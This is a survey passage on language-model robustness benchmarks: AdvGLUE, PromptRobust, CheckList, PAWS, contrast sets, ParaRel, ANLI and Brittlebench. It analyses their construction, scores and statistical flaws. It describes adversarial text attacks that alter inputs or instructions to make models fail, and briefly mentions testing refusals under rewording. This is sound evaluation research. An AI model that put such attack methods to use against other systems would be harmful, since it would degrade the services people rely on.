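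Of the 4,978 items in the final test set, 2,546 have changed words, 1,685 have changed sentences, and 747 were written by people or built from templates. Wang and colleagues exempted these 747 items and the 1,013 items with added distractions from the filters because they considered them already valid.

The estimate of human accuracy compares one of the five people's answers, picked at random, with the majority answer. The match ranged from 85% for QNLI to 92% for RTE. These figures are less reassuring than they sound because every item had to have at least four matching answers out of five, so the expected figure could not have been lower than 80%.

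Some faulty items also remained. In one published example, an attack meant to paraphrase "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" produced "You can learn MMA at 24?" The other question in the pair asks about learning MMA at 24, so the two questions now mean the same thing. The answer key still labels them as different, so a model that reads them correctly is marked wrong.

### Reading the scores

ELECTRA-large, one of the strongest language models of its time, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa-large scored 60.86 on AdvGLUE, the highest of the ten models and training methods that Wang and colleagues tested. Training methods meant to improve robustness gave mixed results. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points and lowered BERT's by 3.4.

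These drops don't estimate how often a model fails on ordinary misspelled or reworded text, because most of the items were chosen because three models got them wrong. Suppose a model misreads 1% of reworded sentences, and an attack tries 20 independent rewordings of each of 1,000 sentences. The attack will find at least one failure for about 182 of the sentences (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%). The model would score zero on a benchmark made of those failures, although it reads 99% of rewordings correctly.

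The same selection explains how models can do worse than chance. Guessing among MNLI's three labels would give about 33%, but ELECTRA scored 14.62% and 20.22% on the two halves of that task. The danger looks smaller when measured by the share of sentences that yielded a usable attack. From every 100 sentences that a surrogate had originally classified correctly, an average attack method produced about two to seven examples that passed every filter, depending on the task.

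Selecting items this way may also be unfair to models that resemble the surrogates. Wang and colleagues reply that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, scored lower than RoBERTa, which was. This shows that the items can be hard for other models too, but the pattern varies by task. ELECTRA did much worse than RoBERTa on MNLI and RTE, about the same on SST-2, and better on QNLI and QQP.

AdvGLUE also measures accuracy rather than consistency. ELECTRA's two averages come from different sets of items, so their difference doesn't show how many answers the attacks changed. To count those changes, a tester would have to match each altered item to its GLUE original and run the model on both. This is impossible for the 747 human-written and template items, which have no GLUE original. Outsiders would also find it difficult for the rest, because Wang and colleagues keep the test set hidden and have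 published only a smaller development set.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's models, came closer by comparing the hidden test items with the corresponding GLUE data. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88.32% to 78.41%, and GPT-3.5's from 79.14% to 67.37%. The best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time had scored 65.77%, a drop of 26.89 points. GPT-4's drop is much smaller than those from 2021, but it still measures lost accuracy and not the number of flips.

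### PromptRobust

When a language model classifies film reviews, it receives an instruction and then a review. AdvGLUE alters the review, while *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), first released as PromptBench, alters only the instruction. It searches for a single altered instruction that causes as many errors as possible across a whole dataset, so one bad wording can affect every answer.

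They used seven attacks at four levels. The examples below all start from an instruction that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer".

| Level | Attack | Example of the change | Average performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| Word | TextFooler | "prof", "calculate the address" | 31% |
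| Word | BertAttack | "calculate the sum" | 33% |
| Sentence | CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| Sentence | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" | 11% |
| Semantic | Translation into English from six other languages | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

Zhu and colleagues summarise these results as a 33% drop for word-level attacks and 20% for character-level ones. (Their introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, but the detailed results don't support it.) The percentages are performance drop rates:

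PDR = 1 − (score with the altered instruction ÷ score with the original instruction)

A model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right with the original instruction and 60 with the altered one loses 20 points of accuracy and has a PDR of 1 − 60/80 = 25%. A weaker model that goes from 20 right answers to 10 loses only 10 points but has a PDR of 50%. The formula therefore makes weak models look especially fragile. The open model Vicuna had the highest average PDR, at 69%, but with unaltered instructions it averaged only 21% on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%.

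The way Zhu and colleagues chose the original instructions may also inflate the drops. They wrote ten of each type, tested them all and attacked the three that worked best. Some of those three probably did well partly by luck, or because their exact wording happened to suit the model, so even a harmless rewording would tend to lower the score.

Several of the word-level changes also alter the task. An instruction to "calculate the sum" may reasonably lead a model to add numbers when it should solve an equation. Five volunteers compared a sample of 100 altered instructions with the originals, and on average they judged at least 85% acceptable. They rejected one that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" when the original told it to choose. Leaving out the unacceptable instructions lowered the word-level drops only slightly, to 29% for TextFooler and 31% for BertAttack.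 However, the volunteers were fairly lenient, and accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a rewording of an instruction to answer a question.

Adding three solved examples to the instruction made it more robust, reducing the average PDR from 33–34% to about 21%.

Zhu and colleagues also combined altered instructions with AdvGLUE items. GPT-4 scored 81.48% with clean instructions and clean data, 66.91% with clean instructions and AdvGLUE data, and 10.73% when TextFooler had also altered the instructions. In the last condition, it scored 2.03% on SST-2 and 0% on RTE. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Scores this close to zero suggest that GPT-4 had stopped giving either permitted answer, perhaps because the permitted answers were no longer clear from the instruction.

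### AdvGLUE++ and newer models

DecodingTrust added AdvGLUE++, a set of attacks made for newer chatbot-style models such as Alpaca, because the surrogate models used to build AdvGLUE were old. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to measure how much less accurate compressed models are on the altered GLUE items than on the originals.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran both benchmarks on more than a hundred models. Averaged over the five tasks, some of the scores were:

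| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 85.4% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 67.1% |
| Grok 4 | 80.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 64.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 72.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.0% | 60.2% |

GPT-5's score is not directly comparable with the 78.41% that GPT-4 scored in 2023, which it barely exceeds, because the two models answered different questions. GPT-4's 78.41% comes from AdvGLUE's hidden test set. The percentages that Deniz and colleagues report for SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 148, 148, 78 and 81, the sizes of AdvGLUE's public development sets. Zhu and colleagues' 66.91% for GPT-4 also fits the development sets, so it is the better comparison. It suggests a gain of about 12 points for GPT-5 and 18 for Gemini 3. Small differences mean little, because the two studies used different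 prompts and one answer on QQP or RTE changes the score on that task by more than a percentage point.

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ both contain attacks, although Deniz and colleagues describe AdvGLUE as "clean conditions" and AdvGLUE++ as the adversarial version. Their study gives no scores on the original GLUE items, so a low score may come from the attacks, ordinary mistakes or faults in the answer key. Claude 4.5, for example, scored 27.6% on the MNLI part of AdvGLUE++, which is below chance. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 9 points higher than Claude 4.5 on AdvGLUE++ overall, but this does not establish that it copes better with reworded text in general.

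The same gap affects one of their main conclusions. They found that training a small open model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lowered its combined score on the two benchmarks from 56.9 to 2.6, and they call this a collapse of robustness. But guessing would score about 47, so it seems more likely that the grading program couldn't use the model's answers. Running the model on the original GLUE items would show whether it fails there too.

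Deniz and colleagues also test whether models still refuse harmful requests after someone rewords them.

### Why old attacks lose force

An attack exploits the mistakes of a particular model, and other models often don't share them. Jin and colleagues took long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one small network and gave them to BERT, which classified 87.9% correctly. AdvGLUE's filter removes attacks that work on only one surrogate, but BERT and RoBERTa are closely related, so an attack that fools both may still fail on a model with a different design and far more training. When DecodingTrust broke down GPT-4's results by attack, word-level methods succeeded about 20% of the time and TextBugger's typos 9.4%, even though every item had been selected because it fooled all three surrogates.

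A model can therefore do well on an old set and still be easy to attack. In PromptRobust, ChatGPT's performance fell by 34% on average when BertAttack searched for altered instructions against ChatGPT itself. It fell by 18% with the most damaging instructions that the same attack had found against the small model T5-large, and by 6% with those found against Vicuna. Instructions that BertAttack had made against another model, UL2, even improved Vicuna's performance by 70% on average, though the results varied widely.

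The same caution applies to GPT-4's average PDR of 8%. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the instructions they had made to attack ChatGPT, because searching for new ones would have taken too many queries.

Old test items also become easier for reasons unrelated to robustness. AdvGLUE's development items have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them, with their answers, during training. As scores rise, mislabelled items like the MMA question also make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and eventually a model that understands English better may not score higher.

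Making fresh changes to test questions avoids the problem of memorised items, but it isn't necessarily a new attack. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) used BERT to substitute words in law exam questions and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still did relatively well, especially on multiple choice. The software filled in words that BERT rated as plausible and didn't search for ones that make Gemini fail, so the result is closer to a test of average performance on altered text than to an estimate of the worst case.

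## Text benchmarks written by people

An attack program that swaps words in a sentence can't check whether the meaning stays the same, and people rejected more than half of the AdvGLUE candidates they read. People who write the changed versions themselves can avoid many of these rejects, and they can also write the near-misses that contrast tests need. The best-known benchmarks of this kind date from 2019 to 2021. Their scores are for models that are now obsolete, but researchers still use the designs.

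### CheckList

CheckList borrows from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. The tester lists abilities that a task needs, such as coping with negation, names or typos, and writes up to three types of test for each. These examples are for services that label text as positive, negative or neutral:

| Test type | What should happen | Example |
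|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple sentence gets its known correct label | "The food is not poor." is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | The label stays the same | A tweet asks an airline to fly to Canada instead of Cuba |
| Directional expectation | The score moves in a known direction, or at least not the opposite one | Adding "You are lame." does not make a tweet more positive |

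Testers generate the sentences in bulk from templates. For example, four negations, five verbs and ten things put into the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" make 200 negative sentences. Testers can also get words from a language model. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa produced "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts by hand.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial services and on a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews. These were some of the failure rates:

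| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Typo | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Added negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

A service can fail 100% of a test's sentences without misreading all negation, because the sentences are so alike that a single fault can make it fail them all. Nobody knows how often real customers write sentences of that form. But the tests do find faults that don't show up in ordinary scores. RoBERTa was 93.9% accurate on film reviews containing a negation, but it failed 30.2% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

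The directional test in the first table is weaker than it looks, because a model that gives every tweet the same score never raises its score and so passes. That model also passes every invariance test, and only the minimum functionality tests would expose it. Other directional tests require a particular new answer. For example, if two questions about the population of England mean the same thing, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them should make the model say that they differ. BERT failed 35.1% of the cases in a similar test that changed names.

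CheckList also helped people find more bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to write minimum functionality tests for a BERT model. Those who had CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 bugs that they considered worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. A Microsoft team that had already tested its own service extensively found many new bugs in a CheckList session of about five hours.

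*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that other researchers have since built CheckList-style tests for hate-speech detectors and clinical models, but it lists the difficulty of designing templates as a weakness of the method. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) automates this kind of testing with 36 rules for how an output should respond to a changed input. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%. Rates for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%, so the average depends heavily on which rules the tester includes.

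### PAWS

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but describe different journeys. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, and tests whether a model can identify which pairs have the same meaning.

Programs generated these pairs, and people checked them. One program reordered the words of real sentences, and another translated sentences into German and back. Human raters repaired or rejected the reordered sentences, and five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. The benchmark keeps a pair only if at least four of the five agreed. One excluded pair was the question of why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five raters thought these were different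 questions.

A BERT model trained on ordinary question pairs from the website Quora was 90.5% accurate on other ordinary Quora pairs but 33.5% accurate on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model would score about 31% by calling every pair a paraphrase and about 69% by calling none a paraphrase. BERT's score suggests that it labeled almost any two questions with the same words as paraphrases. That shortcut usually works on ordinary Quora data, where 80% of the pairs with identical words are paraphrases.

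Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% without changing its score on ordinary pairs. A simpler model that ignores most word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT could therefore use word order, but its earlier training had rarely required it.

*PARAPHRASUS* (2024) reports that Llama and some other language models underperformed on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. It offers a wider collection of tests because performance on one dataset is weak evidence of how well a model recognises paraphrases in general. PAWS tests whether a model can tell that two sentences mean the same thing, which doesn't measure consistency directly. A model might do this well and still answer the two sentences differently when asked them as separate questions.

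### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues edited test items so that the correct answer changed. In a film review that called a premise "promising" but said the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience, they made the premise "perfect" and the connection "deep". The edited items close to an original item *x* form its contrast set, C(*x*). A model passes the set only if it gets every item right:

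contrast consistency = share of sets in which ŷ(x′) = y(x′) for every x′ in C(x) and for x itself

Here ŷ is the model's answer and *y* the correct one. The calculation is the same as for worst-case accuracy, except that the correct answer differs between versions. These are results for six of the ten datasets, each with a model that was among the best for its task in 2020:

| Task | Edits per set | Score on original test | Score on edited items | Contrast consistency |
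|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| For or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Calculations from a passage (DROP) | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Statements about photographs (NLVR2) | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Grammar of ambiguous phrases (UD English) | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

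The last column is not comparable between rows, because a set with five edits is harder to pass than a set with one.

On the film reviews, the model got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions wrong, and it failed 22.2% of the sets. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, so if its accuracy on the originals was typical of the reviews that Gardner and colleagues edited, it almost never got both versions wrong. Because there are only two labels, getting exactly one version right means giving both the same label, even though one praises the film and the other condemns it.

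The grammar test results show a similar pattern. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs with "demanded". The program usually attached both phrases to the same word, regardless of their meaning.

Edited items might be harder than the originals, so members of Gardner's team who had not written the items took four of the tests. Their accuracy on film reviews fell by 0.4 points from the original to the edited items, compared with 9.6 for the model. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so added difficulty explains some of the model's drop on that test. Some of the DROP edits add a step of reasoning, but the model scored better on those (67.5) than on edits that changed the order of events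 (47.3).

Gardner and colleagues wrote the edits without seeing how a model answered, so their results avoid the selection that lowers AdvGLUE scores. The drops in score estimate how well these models handled the near-misses an expert would think of.

### ParaRel

ParaRel tests whether a model completes differently worded statements of one fact with the same answer. It contains 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as which company makes a product, with between 2 and 20 phrasings for each relation. Elazar and colleagues gathered the phrasings from earlier collections, Wikipedia and their own knowledge of English. They then asked graduate students to check a sample of 156, and the students judged 95.5% to be paraphrases.

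Its consistency score is pairwise agreement, here for a relation with *n* phrasings and a set *D* of subjects:

consistency = Σ_d Σ_{k<l} 1[a_k(d) = a_l(d)] / (|D| · n(n − 1)/2)

Here *a_k*(*d*) is the model's answer for subject *d* in phrasing *k*, and 1[…] counts the matches. The overall score averages 31 relations. The other seven allow several correct answers (Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria), so two different answers need not conflict. BERT-large gave these answers to three phrasings of each fact:

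| Fact | Answers | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| Developer of iCloud | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |

BERT-large was the most consistent of the seven models tested, at 61.1% overall, with scores ranging from 44% on ownership to 92% on capitals. It was more consistent on facts it got right in at least one phrasing (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%). The models had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation, which made consistent answers more likely. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) improved the data but kept that restriction.

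Elazar and colleagues also tried to make a smaller BERT model more consistent by penalising it when its predictions differed between phrasings. On relations it had not trained on, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they left out the ordinary language training that ran alongside the penalty, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that comes from always giving the most common answer.

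### How much variation comes from wording

ParaRel covers isolated facts, while Srikanth and colleagues reworded problems that need some everyday reasoning. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the model has to determine whether she is getting a strike. The problem then adds that the ball "falls in the gutter first", and the model has to determine whether this makes the strike more or less likely.

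Researchers took 1,000 problems from four datasets and paid online workers to reword them, with three workers for each problem. As the workers typed, the screen showed how many words they had reused, which encouraged them to vary their language. One of the researchers then checked every rewording in context and kept 7,782. Three other people checked a sample of 100, and the four judges mostly agreed on which were valid.

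Their measure P_C, the chance that a model earns the same credit on two wordings of one problem, also shows how much of the variation in its results comes from wording. If *A* is accuracy, the total variance of right and wrong answers is A(1 − A), and the part that arises between wordings of the same problem is (1 − P_C)/2. So:

share due to wording = ((1 − P_C)/2) / (A(1 − A))

On the dataset with the bowling problem, RoBERTa's accuracy was 84.6% and its P_C was 90.1%. The share of variation due to wording is therefore 0.0495/0.130, or 38%. Across Srikanth and colleagues' four datasets, this share is 37% to 45% for RoBERTa and 43% to 58% for DeBERTa. The rest of the variation arises because some problems are harder than others however they are worded. Better wording would not necessarily remove 38% of the errors, since a new wording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

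All of these figures are corrected because the researchers deliberately chose many problems that were difficult for RoBERTa. Without the correction, RoBERTa's accuracy on the bowling dataset's rewordings was 53.8%.

RoBERTa models trained on 5% or less of the available examples gave every problem the same answer, like the "yes" model described earlier, so they were highly consistent but only about 50% accurate.

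On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was less consistent on the human rewordings than on automatic ones. People varied the words and grammar more, so tests that rely on automatic rewording may make models look more consistent than they are. But people also changed the meaning more, which may explain some of the difference. The study's loose rule allowed "The man got a discount" to become "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

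### ANLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people, instead of an attack program, write statements to fool a model. Each writer saw a passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither) and wrote a statement that fit the label, given the passage. The writer saw the model's answer immediately and, if it was right, tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked the statements that had fooled the model.

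One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch and left as the crowd chanted its name. A writer added, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This statement follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neither following from the passage nor contradicting it.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. After each one, they trained a stronger model on the new examples and asked people to fool it. The share of statements that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages.

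ANLI's test sets contain only statements that the model used in that round got wrong. In the first round, BERT gave the label the writer intended for about 70% of the statements people wrote to trick it, but the selection means it scores 0% on that round's test set. Later rounds used several versions of RoBERTa in turn, which scored about 20% on their own test sets, where guessing would give 33%. Like AdvGLUE scores, which are partly based on ANLI items, these scores don't show how often a model fails on ordinary text.

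A wrong answer on ANLI does not show that a model is inconsistent, because no item has a second version that should receive the same answer. The error may come from an unfamiliar phrase, a miscalculation or a missing fact. An expert who labelled 500 items from each round found that 58% needed outside knowledge or extra reasoning, such as knowing that Rwanda has no coast. ANLI is better understood as a test of difficulty, and it stayed difficult for some years. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that it was the hardest of five similar benchmarks, and that the larger Llama and Mistral models did not score above 70%.

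### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Recent models rarely confuse New York with Florida, but they can still miss a change to a well-known problem. In a classic puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time. If the puzzle is changed so that the boat has room for all three, the answer is a single crossing, but a model may still give the usual sequence of trips.

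*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous puzzles that had been made trivially easy. Even models that reason at length before answering gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the same easy problem had a different setting, so familiar wording caused a large part of the mistakes. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same error in eleven models, using 149 variations on 25 logic puzzles. The models solved almost all the original puzzles but did significantly worse than people on the variations.

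A model may fail on a slightly altered version of a famous puzzle because it treats the change as a misprint, which would be reasonable since users do make mistakes. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this explanation. Small changes to school-level problems had often cut scores by more than 60%, even for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The researchers then told the models that the problems contained no errors and should be answered exactly as written. This helped somewhat, but most of the gap remained, and scores on the original problems generally fell.

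A model that corrects apparent mistakes, for example by reading "plnaet" as "planet", does better on invariance tests but worse on tests where the odd detail is deliberate. Testers who use only typos and rewordings would miss the second effect.

Models still had this problem in June 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models genuine riddles and lookalikes that contain no trick. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes, and looked for a clever answer to about half of the lookalikes. All nine showed this pattern, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest at 91% overall. Part of the gap comes from memory. When given the first 40% of each riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that remembered more riddles also solved more. Their scores on the genuine riddles therefore overstate how well they reason.

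### Costs, habits and leaks

Careful writing takes time, which keeps the sets small. An edit for a contrast set usually took one to three minutes, but the grammar items took about 15, and ANLI took nearly five minutes of writing for each statement that fooled the model and passed the check. BoolQ has only 70 contrast sets, so its consistency of 59% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

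Writers also have habits that a model can learn. Gardner and colleagues point out that in SNLI, an older collection of paired sentences, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by reserving some writers for the test set. Before BERT trained on any ANLI data, it scored 19.9% on those writers' items and 19.8% on the whole test set. After it trained on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% and 50.5%. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it appeared only after BERT trained on the other writers' items, so a few points of its gain probably came from learning their style.

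Publishing these tests weakens them further. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) notes that other researchers have found ANLI items in the training data of language models, but argues that the items are still hard. In a paired test, a model that has memorised only the original items will show a larger drop in score on the changed versions than it should, and if it has memorised both, the drop may disappear.

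Old items are easy to replace when a model writes the changes. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to make 3,000 edits to SNLI items, and people checked only 10% of them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, then checks whether the model being tested picks that option. If it doesn't, someone has to read the rewritten question to find out whether the tested model missed the change or the old answer is still correct.

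## Automatic typos, rewordings and format changes

The easiest way to perturb a test question is with a program, which can add typos, move spaces or ask a language model for a paraphrase without using the tested model's responses. Every model can then answer the same altered questions, which, unlike those in AdvGLUE and ANLI, were not chosen because a model got them wrong. A drop in score on these questions therefore better indicates how a model handles messy everyday input, as long as the perturbations resemble what people type.

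### HELM and FormatSpread

In 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) tested models on questions with mild changes, such as common misspellings and different capitalisation. It scored each question by the model's worst answer to any version. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, this rule lowered the score of TNLG v2, one of the largest language models of the time, from 72.6% to 38.9%. HELM left out adversarial attacks because they need many queries to each model. It also left out long writing tasks because it is hard to say how a typo in the request should affect the ideal response.

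Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. Their program, FormatSpread, treats a prompt as a series of labelled fields, such as "Passage: … || Answer: …". It can change the capitals in the labels, the mark after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. The same prompt might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". The program then looks for the best and worst layouts:

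spread = highest accuracy in any format − lowest accuracy in any format

Testing every format on every question would take too long, so the program uses half its tests to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. It tests formats on small batches of questions and returns more often to the ones that look best or worst so far.

With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. Sclar and colleagues found the widest spread, 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. The format could also change which model did better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B won by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least 2 points in another.

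These models are now old, but the problem has persisted. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that small formatting changes still altered GPT-4o's answers, and that training models on varied formats didn't fully fix it.

### How Brittlebench perturbs a question

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It applies 15 perturbations, in four groups, to questions from existing benchmarks. The examples here are invented:

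| Group | Perturbations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, deleted stop words (such as "the"), spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words, split words | Which plan et has the short est year? |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end | """""Which planet has the shortest year?""""" |
| Augmentation | a persona, an emotional plea, an added explanation | This matters a lot to me. Which planet has the shortest year? |
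| Paraphrasing | new words, new grammar, free rewording | Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? |

Some default settings are severe. The typo program selects each word with a 50% chance, then alters each character in a selected word with a 50% chance, which makes the text much messier than most people's typing. The spacing program has a 10% chance of inserting one to ten spaces after each character, so a 100-character question gets about ten gaps.

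Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In the other two, models write short programs (HumanEval) or solve school maths problems (GSM8K). The main tests cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, its fastest setting.

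Romanou and colleagues checked whether the altered questions still had the same answer. Three experts read 35 examples for each multiple-choice benchmark and each of the four riskiest perturbations (typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 then judged 2,400 examples and rejected only five, or 0.2%. The experts agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of examples. Since GPT-5 accepted nearly everything, the experts probably rejected most of the other 6%, which would put the share of faulty questions well above 0.2%. Even a few per cent would matter, because typos lowered Opus 4.5's score by only about 4 points.

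The paraphrases came from GPT-4o. Experts rated them from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

### Accuracy drops

These are some of the results from the October revision, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks and without solved examples in the prompt. The last four columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
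|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each drop is for the perturbation in the group that lowered the model's average most. Among word-level perturbations, random runs of spaces hurt Opus 4.5 most. Deleting stop words lowered its score by 4.56 points, typos by 4.28, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. Typos were the word-level perturbation that hurt GPT-5 most. Llama-3.1-8B has a zero under paraphrasing because all three kinds of paraphrase improved its score.

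Taking the worst result exaggerates the difference between groups, because the word-level group has six chances to include a damaging perturbation and the paraphrasing group has three. On average, word-level perturbations lowered Opus 4.5's score by 3.2 points and paraphrases lowered it by 0.1. GPT-5's average drop was almost as large for paraphrases (5.0 points) as for word-level perturbations (5.5).

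GPT-5's results are also oddly uniform. Every perturbation outside the padding group lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. That includes spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score in the main tests by more than 1.1 points without solved examples. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so some of GPT-5's losses may come from a difference in how the batches ran and not from the wording.

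With only six benchmarks, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the word-level drop runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the results don't show which model is more fragile.

Small open models had the most trouble with padding. Adding quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 21.61 points, although it left every word of the question unchanged. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the model's accuracy with quotation marks was 10.67%. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that many of its responses didn't contain an answer in the required form.

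Heavier changes and combinations of changes lower accuracy more. In separate tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased, while extra spaces and new lines had irregular effects. Applying two perturbations in turn to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the two affected the result.

Brittlebench has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini model. It also doesn't show how GPT-5 performs when it reasons for longer.

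### Reasoning and written answers

Asking Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but barely more robust. Romanou and colleagues tested this with typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 answers for every one it made wrong, but the drop in accuracy caused by the perturbations shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. These drops are not comparable with the main results, where the same three perturbations lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. A judge model also rated the written reasoning as worse when the prompts were perturbed.

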